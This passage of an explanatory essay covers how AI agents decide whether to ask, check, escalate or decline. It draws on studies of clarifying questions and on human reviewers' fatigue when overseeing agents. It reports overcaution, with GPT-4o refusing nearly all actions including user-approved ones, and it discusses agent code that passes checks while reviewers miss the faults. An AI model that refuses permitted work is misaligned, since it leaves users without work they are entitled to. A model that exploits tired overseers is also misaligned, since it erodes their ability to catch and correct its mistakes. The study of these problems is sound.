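With instructions alone, GPT-4o refused nearly everything, even actions the user had explicitly approved. The checkpoint did better on both measures for most of the models. But a program that can only block actions cannot make a model more willing to act, so the rise from 29% to 79% for Claude Opus 4.6 must have another explanation, perhaps different instructions in that version of the test. There were also only 24 authorized tasks, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points. The study is decent evidence for checking preconditions outside the model. It didn't include an agent that stops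 below a confidence threshold, so it cannot show that sorting doubts by cause works better than using such a threshold.

### Who can resolve the doubt

Neither study directly tests which causes call for asking, checking or declining, but much of the answer follows from who has the missing fact or permission. The table adds unchecked claims and chance events to AgentAbstain's eight causes.

| Cause | What to do first | Who or what can resolve it |
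| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing parameter | Ask for it by name | The user |
| Ambiguous action | Offer the possible readings | The user |
| Unverified claim | Check it | A source that doesn't depend on the claim |
| Conflicting evidence | Find out which source is current | Whoever maintains the records |
| Conflicting constraints | Escalate, with both constraints attached | A person with authority to relax one of them |
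| High stakes | Describe the exact action and request approval | A person with authority over the action |
| Insufficient tools | Defer | Another agent or person who has the tool |
| Tool failure | Retry once, then hand over | Whoever runs the tool |
| Emergent risk | Stop and report the danger | The person responsible for the harm it could do |
| Chance event | Decide on the odds, or decline | Nobody |

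Asking the wrong person can be worse than not asking. The employee who requested a payment probably doesn't know the supplier's account number but may still reply, "Looks fine to me." If the agent records this as confirmation, the number will appear verified when it isn't.

A case can be held up for more than one reason. If the account is unverified and the payment also needs approval, the agent should usually verify the account first, so that the manager only has to look at the case once. If the manager is likely to refuse for another reason, such as a spending freeze, the agent should ask about that first, because a refusal would make the check unnecessary.

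Chance events are the exception because nobody has an answer, so waiting for one is pointless. An agent can still act on the odds, as in state (a), but it should decline if it has nothing useful to offer, as with the market forecasts.

### Coding agents that ask or assume

Programmers' requests to coding agents often leave out details, such as how the program should handle an empty file. The agent can ask or quietly assume an answer. *Ambig-SWE* divides the skill of handling such requests into three steps: noticing that something is missing, asking a targeted question, and using the answer.

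In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a separate agent to notice missing information. Their system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, resolved 69.4% of software problems from which they had removed details, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions about simple problems and more about complex ones. These results suggest that models can recognize many of the gaps in a request when that is their only job.

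*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests whether each question is worth asking. For example, if a user asks for a program that sorts names, the agent could ask whether capital letters should affect the order. CONTRA first checks that the question is relevant and that the request doesn't already answer it. It then writes three programs that assume capitals matter and three that assume they don't, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups give reliably different outputs for at least one input. The input "alice, Bob" could show such a difference, because a program that puts capitals first returns "Bob, alice", while one that ignores capitals returns "alice, Bob".

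This is a simple version of the value of information, without any estimate of how likely each answer is. Fang and colleagues compared it with three other methods, including Edwards and Schuster's, on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones. The figures are averages over four models:

| Method | Needed questions that it asked | Questions asked that were needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model decides for itself | 19% | 42% |
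| Ask-or-Assume | 24% | 33% |
| ClarifyGPT, which asks when sample programs disagree | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

Even the best method missed more than 60% of the questions it should have asked, though each method could ask at most five per task. Comparing the programs also removed some needed questions. Without that step, GPT-5-mini asked 39% of the needed questions instead of 35%, but a larger share of its questions were unnecessary.

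CONTRA's test also doesn't measure how much the difference matters, so a question about capital letters passes as easily as one about whether to delete the original file. For the invoice, an agent could apply a similar test with little effort by working out whether it would pay under each possible answer. But to decide which question to ask first, it would still need to know what each mistake would cost.

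### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks a model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", express uncertainty and limit side effects. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling what they do in the real world. An agent following these rules could reasonably name a draft document without asking, but should be much slower to guess which document to delete. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists stating assumptions and asking questions among an earlier version's guidelines, and these guidelines are defaults, not firm rules.

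In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They think firm rules make most sense when errors are so serious that predictable behaviour becomes essential, or when there is reason to distrust individual judgment. They also say that excessive caution has real downsides, and ask Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee it and stop its actions. By this reasoning, a company might let an agent judge for itself when to ask about the format of a report but set a fixed rule for large, irreversible payments.

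AgentAbstain gives some reason to doubt that general guidance is enough. The tested models, including several from both companies, refused or asked in 63% of responses to tasks that would change something and 62% for tasks that only called for a report. So they were hardly more cautious when a mistake could have lasting effects.

### When the reviewer has too much to review

Handing a decision to a person helps only if that person thinks about it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who receive constant requests for approval stop reading them carefully, and people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop,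 though they do not claim to have observed it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people miss an agent's mistakes. In the experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had explained that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

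A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, people reviewing a queue in which most cases are fine may miss many of the faults.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the broader problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious mistake gets through. Suppose an agent refers 200 payments a day to a finance manager who has time to study 40. Ten of the 40 riskiest payments are wrong, as are 10 of the other 160, and each wrong payment costs 100. The manager catches every error in the payments they study and approves the rest unread.

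| What happens | Wrong payments stopped | Loss prevented per referral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager could study all 200 | 20 | 10 |
| The agent refers 200, and the manager studies 40 at random | 4 | 2 |
| The agent refers only the 40 riskiest | 10 | 25 |

The agent stops more than twice as many wrong payments when it refers a fifth as many cases. Referring another payment with a one-in-sixteen chance of being wrong prevents a loss of 6.25 on average if the manager has time to check it. But if the manager is already choosing 40 cases at random from 200, the extra referral takes attention from riskier payments and increases the expected loss by about 0.75.

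A fixed referral cost of 5 is therefore wrong once the queue is full. The cost should also reflect what the manager could have prevented by studying something else. Any cost between 6.25 and 25 would lead the agent to refer only the 40 riskiest payments. At a cost of 20, for example, the threshold for paying drops from 0.95 to 0.80. If the manager holds unread cases instead of approving them, the backlog grows by 160 a day, and the backlog from one working week would take 20 days to clear.

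Sorting cases by cause also shortens the manager's queue. If an invoice lacks only a reference number, the agent can ask the user for it, and it can check many accounts with the supplier. But users and suppliers have limited attention too, so the agent shouldn't simply pass the 160 cases to them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies, including grouping related actions for review, asking reviewers for their own view before showing them the agent's, and planting known errors. Planting errors would let a company estimate the share that reviewers catch and put that figure in its cost table. For example, a manager who studies a random 40 of 200 cases should catch about one planted error in five, and the agent could use that rate to value a referral. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge employees'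 performance.

### Could costs alone lead to the same choices?

The tables above contain only ordinary expected costs, so a defender of the single probability could reply, as with status labels, that an agent wouldn't need to store the cause if it modelled every possible question, check and referral.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They look for the policy under which the agent seeks help as rarely as possible, while limiting how often it goes without help that would have improved its result. They prove that the best policy is to seek help when the probability that it would improve the result is above a threshold. As with learning to defer, these need not be the cases where the agent is least sure.

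The agent must learn this probability from experience, but it finds out whether help matters only in cases where it gets help. The algorithm therefore sometimes asks at random even when the estimated benefit is low. If the company in the example set the rate of such requests at 5%, about 8 of the manager's 40 daily reviews would go to cases that didn't seem to need them. That is a large share, but without these requests the agent could keep failing to ask about a type of case that it wrongly believes is safe.

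In tests on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help much less often with this method than when it decided for itself, and it failed to ask when it needed help at a similar or lower rate. But each test had only one kind of helper and counted every request as an equal burden. To choose among several helpers, an agent would have to estimate, for each case, how likely each helper is to have the answer, what the agent would do after each possible reply, and what else the helper could have done with the time. It would also have to consider the order of its requests. With only five possible questions, there are 325 ways to ask one or more of them in sequence, before counting the possible answers.

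Few companies have the data for such a model, but they could start collecting it by logging each referral, its cause, and whether the reply changed what the agent did. The cause would still be useful in the model because it helps predict who will have the answer.
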